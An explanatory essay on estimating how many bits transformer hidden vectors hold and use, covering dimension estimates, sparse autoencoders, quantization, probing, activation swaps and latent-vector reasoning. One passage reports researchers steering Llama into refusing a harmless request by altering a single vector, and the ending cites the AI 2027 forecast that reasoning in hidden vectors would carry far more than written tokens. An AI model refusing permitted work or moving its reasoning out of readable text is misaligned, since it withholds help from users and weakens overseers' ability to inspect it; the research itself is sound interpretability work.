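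This shows that the estimators don't measure dimension as mathematicians define it, but the rising estimates may still reflect a real change. The proof concerns arbitrarily small distances, while the estimators use the distances between a few thousand samples. Suppose the samples lie in a strip narrower than the gaps between them. The strip has two dimensions, but at that scale it looks one-dimensional until a layer stretches it sideways.

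Schulte and Rügamer's own measurements are consistent with this. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. If two neighbours at distances of 1 and 1.2 move to 2 and 2.2, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1. If every pair changed this way, the TwoNN estimate would rise from about 5.5 to 10.5. The entropy of the spectrum rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the estimated dimension did. They conclude that the published peaks mostly reflect how the variance is spread over directions, which makes intrinsic dimension and effective rank less different in practice than their definitions suggest.

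### One number with a hundred times the spread

Effective rank can change greatly because of a few very large numbers in a vector. Trained transformers often have such outlier coordinates, and extreme values of this kind also made the steps so coarse when von Strauss rounded hidden vectors to 4 bits. In a hypothetical model of width 4,096, suppose that 4,095 of the numbers vary independently with a variance of 1, and the remaining one has a variance of 10,000, so that its typical deviation is a hundred times larger. The participation ratio is then

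$$\frac{(10{,}000 + 4{,}095)^2}{10{,}000^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 2.0$$

Without the outlier, the effective rank would be 4,095. With the outlier included, the entropy version gives about 20, because it puts less emphasis on the largest variance. An effective rank of 2 could therefore mean that the vectors vary in only two directions, or that they vary in thousands of directions but one has a much larger variance than the rest.

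A coordinate can also be large but nearly constant, in which case it adds little variance but makes the vectors for different texts point in similar directions. Schulte and Rügamer measured an average cosine similarity between the vectors of different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. The Pythia figure means that, once the vectors are scaled to length 1, a component shared by all the texts accounts for about 80 per cent of their squared length, whether that component lies in a few coordinates or many.

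Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance removes the outliers' influence, but it also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise. The original scale may be wrong too, because the learned weights in a normalisation layer can shrink an outlier before the next component reads the vector. The running total may therefore have a very different effective rank from the copy that the attention heads receive.

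### Why dimensions are not bits

If each direction has Gaussian noise with variance $N$, Shannon's formula gives the number of bits it can carry for a given signal variance. Summing over the directions gives

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_i}{N}\right)$$

A signal with variances of 8, 1 and 1 along three directions can carry 2.6 bits if the noise variance is 1 and 11.5 bits if it is 0.01, but its effective rank is 1.5 in both cases. A vector in which only one bfloat16 number varies has one dimension but can carry almost 16 bits, while a vector of ten yes-or-no numbers has ten dimensions but can carry only 10 bits.

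The variance of a direction also doesn't show whether the model needs it. Suppose the direction with variance 8 records the length of an invoice, and a direction with lower variance records whether the invoice is paid. To predict whether the next token is "paid" or "due", the model needs the lower-variance direction and can ignore the other.

In real models, the estimated dimension of the internal vectors does not always rise with the amount of information in the text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the estimated dimension in the middle layers fell, even though shuffled text carries more bits because earlier words no longer help to predict later ones. They also repeated part of their experiment with sequences of 128 tokens instead of 20 and got very similar results, though the longer sequences contain several times as much information.

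Baroni and colleagues compared two sets of sentences that differ only in the word joining the clauses. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" became "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting", with up to four clauses in a row. The sentences match one for one, so choosing a sentence takes the same number of bits in either set. Yet from around the middle peak onwards, all six models had a higher intrinsic dimension for the nested sentences. The estimated dimension therefore seems to depend more on how the model processes a text than on how many bits the text contains.

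They also found that the highest dimension largely follows input length, which seems to conflict with the result for 128 tokens. But their longest inputs were varied 100-word passages, while the shorter ones were sentences built from a few templates, so the difference may come from variety rather than length.

### Sparse autoencoders

To count bits, we need to know which values a vector can take and how often. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) provides an approximate description of this kind. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of $m$ directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. In the version that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses, the SAE multiplies the vector $h$ by a learned table, replaces negative results with zero, and keeps only the $k$ largest:

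$$z = \text{TopK}_k\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\right)\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The $k$ remaining numbers are the strengths of the active features, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. Training adjusts both tables and the offset $b$ to make the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original.

Anyone who has the dictionary can rebuild $\hat{h}$ from the list of active features and their strengths. With $s$ bits for each strength, the *description length* is

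$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k} + k s$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to name $k$ features out of $m$. The researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes on the vectors of two embedding models, using 90 million texts. One of these models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, has a width of 4,096. The table applies the formula to four of their settings, with an assumed 8 bits for each strength.

| Dictionary size | Active features | Bits to name them | Total with strengths |
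|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 169 | 425 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 266 | 522 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 600 | 1,112 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1,460 | 2,484 |

The largest total is 3.8 per cent of the nominal capacity of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. Most of the increase down the table comes from the number of active features, not from the size of the dictionary.

But the researchers choose $k$ before training, and a TopK autoencoder can activate up to $k$ features whether or not the vector contains that many. The precision of the strengths is also an assumption. The total is too high wherever one feature implies another. In their largest dictionary for the other embedding model, the researchers found 114,762 pairs of features in which one is a broader version of the other, such as "Food" and "Potatoes".

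### The part an SAE leaves out

The SAE's unexplained remainder is the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, $h - \hat{h}$. Researchers usually report it as a share of the variance, which has the same weakness as effective rank. Suppose an SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance in a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the remaining 10 per cent is spread evenly over all of them. If this remainder is a hundred times as strong as the noise, it has room for about 13,600 bits, more than five times the largest description in the table. It may hold far less, but the share of variance alone can't show that it does.

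A more informative test replaces the hidden vector with the rebuilt one while the language model runs, and measures how much the cross-entropy of the text rises. If it rises from 3 to 3.1 bits per token, the total increase over 1,000 tokens is 100 bits. The rise can be small even if the remainder contains a lot of information, because the model may not use that information. A small average rise can also hide a large rise on a few tokens. Part of the rise may come from errors that the SAE adds to the vector, since the later layers have never received vectors quite like the rebuilt ones.

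Embedding models don't predict a next token, so this test doesn't apply to the SAEs in the table. For these SAEs, the description length gives the size of an approximate copy of each vector but doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the model.

### Smaller dictionaries and longer descriptions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves limits on describing vectors with fewer active features or a smaller dictionary. It uses "description length" to mean the largest number of features active at once, not a number of bits. Suppose a dictionary of $M$ features describes every vector exactly with at most $K$ active features, and the texts include a rich enough range of feature combinations. Then no other suitable dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ active features for some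 text.

The researchers illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the whole scene would be shorter than two words. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would then need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement", where one word used to be enough.

Removing a feature from the dictionary can add far more bits than it saves. Removing one feature from a dictionary of a million saves almost nothing, but if 100 features must then be active instead of 50, the bits needed to name them nearly double. This is a worst case, and the texts that need the longer description might be rare.

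Real SAEs don't rebuild vectors exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate the vectors. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and $k$ suits the data, such a dictionary should recover the most common true features rather than mixtures of features. Larger dictionaries should keep those features and add rarer ones.

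The researchers tested this by looking for the same directions in SAEs of different sizes, counting two directions as a match if their overlap was at least 0.7. About 73 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAE for one embedding model, and 69 per cent for the other, had a match in every larger SAE. Matched directions could be up to about 45 degrees apart, but random directions overlap by far less than 0.7, so chance can't explain the matches.

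SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for the directions of greatest variance. This suggests that the directions SAEs find are more stable than the spectrum, which depends heavily on the texts. It doesn't establish that every vector is a sum of true features, since a quarter to a third of the directions in the smaller SAEs did not persist.

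Allowing an SAE too few active features can change which features the model appears to have, as well as leave some out. Medium-sized SAEs were worse than small ones at detecting that a text begins with the letter "a", because they had replaced the general feature with narrower ones for "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest SAEs detected it well again. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, the drop in performance at medium sizes disappeared.

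### Twenty-five words the model could say

SAEs learn their dictionaries from the vectors alone. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead built a dictionary from how directions affect the words a model may later produce. Most of their results are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in each number of the hidden vector would change the final hidden vectors at the same position and later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. Multiplying it by the unembedding table $W_U$ gives

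$$W_U J_\ell$$

which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction associated with the model's general tendency to say that token, now or later. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the direction for "spider" is strongly active in the middle layers, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions. In the middle layers, the directions together span most of the hidden vector's dimensions, but the J-space is limited by how many are active at once. To count the active directions in a vector, the researchers added directions to their description of it until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The median count was close to zero in the first third of the layers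 and about 25 from there until shortly before the output.

Naming 25 tokens out of a vocabulary the size of Llama's would take about 340 bits, plus the bits for their strengths. The real amount of information is probably much lower, because related words tend to be active together. When the model read a list of 80 animals, the directions for nearly all of them became active after the first few, including those for animals it hadn't reached yet. Together, these directions mainly indicate one fact, that the list is about animals.

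When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were active at any one point, counting a word as active if it ranked among the top 25 in any of the middle layers. In a single layer, only one or two were active. Six words at up to 17 bits each come to about 100 bits. Attention can still reach the vectors at the earlier words' positions, so the model has not necessarily lost those words.

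After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the hidden vectors' variance. Gurnee and colleagues also made a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model a question about the concept and averaging out everything else in its response. A median of only 6 to 7 per cent of such a vector's variance lay in the J-space, but changing that part affected what the model reported far more than changing the rest did.

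More than nine tenths of the variance lies outside the J-space, and its content is largely unknown. Most SAE features also lie outside it, and many of these record grammar or low-level bookkeeping. Some information is in the J-space during one task but not another. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places even though no number was active in the J-space, so it must have stored the width elsewhere. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space.

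The J-space may also be larger than these measurements suggest, because each direction stands for a single token and many concepts have no single-token name. In some middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified the SAE features closest to the J-space even more than it amplified the J-space directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that their method captures only part of what the model can report. They measured the rest of the vector as variance and as a share of features, so it could hold fewer bits of information than the J-space or many times more.

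## Changing the vector to see what the model needs

Variance is a poor guide to how much the model uses part of a vector. In the J-space experiments, a small part of the vector affected the model's reports more than all the rest. To find out how many bits a model uses, researchers have to change the hidden vector while the model runs and see how the output changes. They can round the vector, add noise to it, erase part of it, or replace it with a vector from another text.

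If a model works as well with a rounded or noisy vector, the number of bits that survive is an upper bound on how many it needs, and it may need far fewer. If a vector from another text makes the model output that text's message, the number of bits needed to identify the message is a lower bound on how many passed through the vector.

### Rounding what the layers read

If a model of width 4,096 still works when each number in its vectors is rounded to 4 bits, it needs at most 16,384 bits from each vector, plus a few for the scale. That is a quarter of the nominal capacity of a bfloat16 vector. If the rounding makes the model worse, 4 bits per number might still be enough, because another way of rounding might keep the information the model needs.

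Most of the evidence comes from engineers trying to make models cheaper to run. *PLoQ* (2026), which tests 4-bit methods on Llama-3.1-8B, describes the standard procedure. It divides the range between a vector's smallest and largest numbers into 15 equal steps of size

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j x_j - \min_j x_j}{15}$$

and moves every number to the nearest of the 16 levels. A single outlier can ruin this. If one number is 59 and the others lie between −1 and 1, the step is 4 and the lowest levels are −1 and 3, so all the numbers except the outlier round to −1.

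Simple rounding like this can severely damage a model's predictions. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) rounded both the weights and the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) of a 300-million-parameter model to 4 bits, and the perplexity rose from 23.6 to 1,727. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per token in bits, so the cross-entropy rose from 4.6 to 10.8 bits per token. Some of that damage came from rounding the weights, so the whole increase can't be attributed to rounding the vectors.

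Better methods use the same number of bits differently. QuaRot, for example, rotates the vector before rounding it, which spreads each outlier over many numbers. An outlier of 59 spread evenly over 4,096 numbers adds only about 0.9 to each. The rotation is reversible, so it doesn't change the information in the vector, and any improvement comes from the choice of code.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) finds that adding each component's output to the running total can make outliers more common during training. Transformers without these additions did slightly worse at full precision but tolerated low-bit rounding much better. There is no reason to think they needed less information about the text.

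Many methods also give extra bits to the parts that rounding damages most. *ResQ* (2024) keeps the directions with the highest variance at 8 bits and the rest at 4. *PLoQ* compares against a setting of *ResQ* that keeps an eighth of the directions at 8 bits. In that setting, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 18,432 bits. *PhaseQuant* (2026) instead adapts the precision to different groups of layers. In its tests of 4-bit rounding, the running total was least stable in the layers where very large values appear or disappear, and relatively stable in the middle layers.

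A strict count also has to include anything else that depends on the text. *PLoQ* chooses some of its directions separately for each prompt, so those directions carry information about the prompt. *ResCom* (2026) adds a correction based on the rounding error, which narrows the perplexity gap between 4-bit and full-precision Llama-3-8B. The corrected model therefore receives more information than the 4-bit numbers alone contain.

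As with the FP4 copies described earlier, these figures are limits on how much a component reads, not on how much the running total stores. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* rounds normalised copies of the running total to 4 bits just before the matrix multiplications in attention and the feed-forward block. *PLoQ* also rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications.

### What later positions can read

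Attention at later positions gets information from a hidden vector only through the *keys* and *values* that each layer computes from it. Keys determine how much weight a position gets, and attention adds up the values using those weights. The model stores both for every earlier token in its *key-value cache*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's keys at one layer contain 1,024 numbers in total, and so do its values. At 16 bits per number, later positions can therefore get at most 32,768 bits from the vector at that layer, half of the vector's nominal capacity.

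In *XQuant*, Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) tested how far they could reduce this. Instead of storing keys and values, they stored a low-precision version of the normalised vector that the layer computes them from, and rebuilt the keys and values when computing attention. For Llama-3.1-8B, they first reduced the vector to the 2,048 numbers that the keys and values depend on. This step by itself loses no information. The table gives their perplexities on Wikipedia text. The second column includes a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 128 numbers, which agrees with the memory they report.

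| Bits per number | Bits per token at each layer | Perplexity | Added cross-entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 6.24 | – |
| 4 | 8,704 | 6.28 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 6,656 | 6.43 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4,608 | 7.74 | 0.31 |

So 8,704 bits are nearly enough to hold what later positions use from one vector at one layer. The perplexity at 2 bits doesn't show that 4,608 bits are too few, because perplexity also depends on the rounding method. When Tomar and colleagues instead rounded the keys and values to the same total size, using a version of an earlier method called KIVI, the perplexity was 9.95. A better code might bring another improvement as large as the difference between these two results.

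They came closer to rounding a whole hidden vector in Llama-2-7B, an older model whose keys and values together have twice as many numbers as the vector. They stored all 4,096 of the vector's numbers after normalisation. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.54 at 4 bits per number, or 17,408 bits in total with the scales and offsets, and to 6.65 at 3 bits per number. But the vector's own position still used its full-precision running total, so this bound also covers only what other positions read.

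Hidden vectors change gradually from layer to layer, so Tomar and colleagues stored only the differences between successive layers for most of the model. With 2 bits for each number in these differences, perplexity in Llama-2-7B rose by about 0.1. The rebuilt input to layer 20 combines the differences from all earlier layers, so this result doesn't reduce the bound on a single vector to 2 bits per number. *ResidualQuant* (2026) applies a similar method to looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, and stores the differences between successive loops.

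All of these bounds are loose. For ordinary prose of fewer than about 5,800 tokens, the entropy of the text is a tighter bound than 17,408 bits.

### Stable regions

Engineers who round a vector choose which differences to discard. Noise can instead reveal which differences the model itself ignores. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the hidden vectors $A$ and $B$ of two prompts, at the last position after the first layer. They ran the first prompt with its vector replaced by a mixture,

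$$A + \alpha (B - A)$$

and measured how far the model's final vector moved as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1.

One of their pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The final vector hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For prompts closer in meaning, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved almost evenly throughout. Janiak and colleagues infer that the space of hidden vectors contains *stable regions*, where changing the vector has little effect on the output. Similar prompts often share a region.

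Untrained models didn't have these jumps. In tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. The regions also seem to be large, because a path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched between positive and negative.

If a model responded only to which region a vector was in, the number of regions would limit how many bits of the vector it used. With a thousand regions, the limit would be about 10 bits. Janiak and colleagues didn't count the regions, and the output isn't perfectly constant within a region, so their results don't show how many bits the model uses.

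A noise test can give one if the noise is random and strong enough. Suppose a model gives the same answers after random noise turns a vector of 4,096 numbers by 30 degrees. The signal then has three times the power of the noise, and Shannon's formula gives

$$\frac{4{,}096}{2} \log_2(1 + 3) = 4{,}096 \text{ bits}$$

At most about 4,096 bits can get through the noise, so the model needs no more than that to give those answers. This limit holds however the information is encoded, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction. The result applies only to the vector that received the noise, since vectors at other positions may carry the same facts undisturbed.

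A model responds more to changes in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden vectors early in the model towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and found the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Some directions represented a concept. For gender, they subtracted the average vector for sentences like "She ran home" from the average for sentences like "He ran home".

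They then turned the vectors towards mixtures of two such directions. If the model responds only to the size of a change, an equal mixture should reach the threshold at the same strength as either direction alone, once the two directions are put on the same scale. They measured this with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if only size matters and higher if mixtures have less effect than single directions. In Gemma-2-9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for the concept directions and was 2.03 for random directions. Five other models gave similar results for concept directions.

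The difference is small in practice. At the median $p$ of 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5 per cent stronger than one direction alone. A mixture of fifty would have to be 29 per cent stronger if the same formula held. The true effect may be larger, because the concept directions only approximate whatever features the model has. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions used overlapped the true ones by about 0.8.

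Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a network that computes with many overlapping features needs this, because it has to suppress interference without suppressing the features. They acknowledge that the flat regions might have another cause, such as general robustness acquired in training. In either case, tests with random noise can make a model seem less sensitive to meaningful changes than it is.

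The effect of changing a vector also depends on what the model is asked. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) asked models to locate a disturbance in their own activations. Very weak noise had no effect, but once the disturbance was strong enough, every model located it with around 80 per cent accuracy or higher. Noise that does not change a model's answer to a trivia question might therefore still change its answer to a question about the noise.

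### Erasing parts of speech

Removal tests show whether a model still works without a property that a probe can decode from its vectors. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property, such as part of speech, then removed the directions it relied on from the vectors. They repeated this until no new linear classifier did noticeably better than always choosing the most common answer. BERT then predicted words from what was left of the vectors.

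BERT identified 94.1 per cent of words from its original last-layer vectors, with every word visible in its input. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about twelve broad parts of speech, which took out 264 directions, accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent, so most of the damage came from which directions they removed rather than how many.

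A probe recognised the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85 and 83 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. But removing this information from the vectors made BERT very slightly better at identifying words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy practically didn't correlate with how much removing the property harmed BERT's performance.

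The random control also works as a compression test. If a model still gets 89.7 per cent of words right without 264 of its vector's 768 dimensions, the remaining 504 are enough for most of the task.

Removing hundreds of directions is likely to remove other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for the others. LEACE calculates a removal after which no linear classifier can use the property. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each kind of removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

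| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Detailed parts of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad parts of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this repetition, removing random directions did even more damage than the original method for two of the three properties, so the method failed its control. For grammatical relations, it had applied 779 projections to vectors of only 768 numbers, so little could survive either kind of removal. The newer methods did more damage than random removal for all three properties, which confirms that BERT uses something in those directions. But the effect is much smaller than with the original method. For grammatical relations, the loss falls from 85 percentage points to between 7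 and 15.

Precisely removing a property can also show where a model uses it. *LEACE* (2023) removed part-of-speech information from different layers of BERT and found only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. Linear probes, by contrast, recover parts of speech best from earlier layers.

Even a precise method may remove more than its target. If invoices from March are nearly always unpaid, the direction for the month may also carry the payment status. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) argues that researchers often can't be sure they changed only one property, so it recommends caution about causal conclusions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that if removing either of two properties has the same effect, the test can't show which one the model relies on.

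These tests also can't rule out that the model uses a piece of information. All three methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so a fact stored in whether two numbers match would survive, and the model could still use it. A drop in accuracy also doesn't measure information in bits. A label with twelve possible parts of speech carries at most 3.6 bits, however much removing it lowers accuracy.

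### Sixty-four messages

Replacing a vector can give a lower bound, in bits, on how much of its information the model uses. Suppose a prompt contains one of 64 equally likely codes (6 bits), and the model has to repeat the code later. Researchers run the model on a *donor* prompt with one code and save the hidden vector at a chosen position and layer. They then run it on a *recipient* prompt, identical except for an independently chosen code, and replace the recipient's vector with the donor's. If the model outputs the donor's code, the code must have come through the vector, because nothing else in the recipient run depends on the donor's code.

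Choosing among 64 codes takes 6 bits. If the output matches the donor's code in 90 per cent of runs, somewhat less than 6 bits got through, and *Fano's inequality* limits how much less. A person who sees only the output and wants to know the donor's code has to learn whether the output is right and, if it's wrong, which of the other 63 codes is correct. With an error rate of $P_e$ and $K$ codes, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

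$$h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K - 1)$$

where $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. For an error rate of 0.1, that is 0.47 + 0.1 × 5.98, or about 1.07 bits. The vector must have carried at least

$$6 - 1.07 \approx 4.9 \text{ bits}$$

about the code. The bound is lower if the 90 per cent is itself uncertain. After 1,000 runs, the true rate could easily be 88 per cent, which gives 4.75 bits.

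This is a lower bound because the vector may carry much more than the test measures. To find out how much more it can pass on, researchers can make the message longer. With 4,096 codes and the same 90 per cent success rate, the bound rises to 10.3 bits. If the rate dropped to 40 per cent with 24-bit codes, the bound would be only 8.6 bits, even though the message is twice as long. Fano's inequality counts partly correct answers as wrong, so it would be worth scoring each character of the code separately before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

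Several controls are needed before the result means much.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No vector: put an average or zero vector in its place | How often the output matches the donor without any message |
| Random vector of the same length | Whether any large disturbance changes the output in a similar way |
| Shuffled vectors: insert the vector of another donor | Whether agreement with the original donor falls to chance, here 1.6 per cent |
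| Other routes blocked: stop later positions from attending to the original code | Whether the recipient's own code was overriding the vector |
| Longer messages | Whether the model can pass on more than the first test required |

Results from blocking other routes must be interpreted most carefully. Later positions may already contain the recipient's code, taken directly from its tokens or from the chosen position in a layer before the swap. The model then has both codes and may output the recipient's. If it outputs the donor's code only after researchers block those routes, the vector can carry the code, but the model may not normally rely on it.

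A swap is bound to succeed when the two prompts differ only in the last word, as in the pair about the house. Replacing the vector at that position after the first layer makes the rest of the run identical to the donor's, so the output is identical too. Janiak and colleagues used unrelated prompts, which are a better test because the earlier positions still contain the recipient's text. But they report movement relative to the full swap, which doesn't show how closely the full swap's output matched the donor's.

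Changing a vector can have a large effect on a model's reply without conveying many bits. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request by changing a vector at a single token position. The refusal changed the whole reply, but choosing between refusing and complying takes at most one bit.

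### Charging attention for information

Researchers can also train a model to use as little information as possible. Murphy did this in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) with small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a hidden vector of 192 numbers for each. Only attention moves information between patches. Murphy placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 attention heads, just before the head's output is added to the patch's vector.

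The bottleneck turns a head's output into a few numbers and adds noise to them, with a mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ that depend on the output. A second small network turns the noisy numbers back into an update. If the image has no influence on $\mu$ and $\sigma$, every patch can get the same standard noise, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The cost of a message measures how far its distribution is from that standard. For one number it is

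$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

in *nats*, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.5 costs 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The average cost is an upper bound on the information that passes through. During training, Murphy added the total cost, multiplied by a factor $\beta$, to the ordinary classification loss, so a higher $\beta$ made communication more expensive.

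The models sorted photographs into 100 classes. Accuracy was 69.2 per cent without attention and 78.2 per cent for an ordinary vision transformer. About one nat of information for every ten patches, summed over all the attention heads, improved accuracy by one or two percentage points. Raising this to one nat per patch added roughly two more. After that, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total information, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the information.

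At the highest penalty on sending information that Murphy analysed in detail, only one of the 36 heads sent anything. Its message to each patch seemed to indicate whether similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch into the same image. The head's message shifted more with 16 copies than with 4, and still more with 64. The same kind of head appeared in all three training runs at that penalty.

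These amounts are tiny compared with the 3,072 bits that 192 numbers take up at 16 bits each, but they cover only what attention adds to a patch's vector. The vector already contains the patch's own appearance, which doesn't count toward these amounts. The task also requires little information, since naming one of 100 classes takes only 6.6 bits per image. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, the version accepted for the ICML 2026 conference, adds models that learn to represent images without class labels.

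Murphy's bound applies to models that learned to limit how much information they send. An ordinary transformer isn't penalised for sending information and may send far more than it needs. Adding a bottleneck to an already trained model would test that model directly, but Murphy points out that the model would then run under conditions that were absent from its training.

### Rare failures, spare copies and unnatural vectors

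With 4-bit storage, the cross-entropy of Llama-2-7B rose by an average of 0.018 bits per token. Every token may have become slightly harder to predict, or 999 tokens out of 1,000 may have stayed the same while the cross-entropy on the other rose by 18 bits, making the right token about 260,000 times less probable. If that token is the amount on an invoice, the average is misleading about what the model needs.

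The losses can differ widely between tasks. When Tomar and colleagues stored the vectors of the chat version of the same model at 3 bits, its score on one summarisation task went from 26.9 to 27.1, but its score on questions that require facts from several documents fell from 31.5 to 19.0. Summarisation may be less affected because it depends less on the exact details that are lost.

Erasing information from one vector can also fail to show that the model uses it, because another vector may hold a copy. For example, the date of an invoice may be in the vectors for both "March" and "in". Erasing the date from only one of them then does no harm, so a researcher who tests them separately could conclude that neither matters. Erasing it from both at once would show that the model uses the date.

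Damage from unnatural vectors causes the opposite error. Finlayson and colleagues compared vectors from real text with artificial ones that had the same mean and the same correlations between numbers. The natural vectors usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the layer in Llama that best distinguished the two kinds, the natural vector grew more in about 98 per cent of pairs. Matching these statistics is therefore not enough to make the model process an artificial vector normally.

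The artificial vectors became more like natural ones in later layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. An artificial vector may therefore do less harm than expected because later layers correct it, or more harm because they move it to the wrong place. They also found that two natural vectors sit in separate basins, with a zone between them where the layers push vectors apart, while two artificial vectors usually share a basin. A vector saved from another real text is much safer to insert than an average or random one, though it may still conflict with the text around it.

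### A lower and an upper bound for the same vector

The strongest test would combine these methods on one vector and one task. In the example with 64 codes, the swap shows that the vector at one position carries at least 4.9 bits about the code. To get an upper bound, researchers could collect the vectors at that position from many other prompts, choose 256 representatives, and replace each new vector with the nearest one. The replacement could carry at most 8 bits, which is enough to identify one of 256 representatives.

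If the model still repeated the code 90 per cent of the time with 256 representatives, it would need between 4.9 and 8 bits from that vector for this task. Rounding each number in the vector to 4 bits would have given an upper bound of 16,384 bits. If the model failed with 256 representatives, the result would be inconclusive, because a different 256 might have worked. The researchers would then have to try more representatives or a better way of choosing them.

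The same replacement has to apply everywhere the information can travel. If the researchers compress only the normalised copy that one layer reads, the information removed from that copy can still pass through the running total. If they leave the code's own tokens visible to later positions, the model can use those tokens instead of the compressed vector. They should therefore replace the running total itself and block the other routes in both tests. They should then repeat both tests with the routes open to see whether the model ordinarily relies on that vector.

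Accuracy on the code would not measure other uses of the vector, such as setting the tone of the next sentence. Researchers can look for those uses by comparing all the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, and by reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Repeating the test with longer codes would then show whether the lower and upper bounds rise together. The 4-bit results can't supply the upper bound for the swaps described here, because they come from different tasks and from limiting different parts of the model.

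## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

A language model normally uses its last hidden vector to choose a token, then takes that token's embedding as its next input. Some researchers build models that take the vector itself as the next input. A vector that replaces a written reasoning step in this way is called a *latent thought*. Latent thoughts are meant to carry more information than tokens can, so removing or swapping them tests fairly directly how much of that extra capacity a model uses.

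### The bandwidth argument

Models usually write a *chain of thought* before answering a hard problem, which is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token passes on at most 17 bits, while an internal vector has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits.

In *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues argue that a model has to put its intermediate results into tokens when a line of reasoning takes more steps in a row than the model has layers, and that each token holds only about as much information as one 16-bit number. They estimate that feeding the whole vector back into the model could transmit over a thousand times more. In the scenario, a fictional AI company adopts this design in early 2027.

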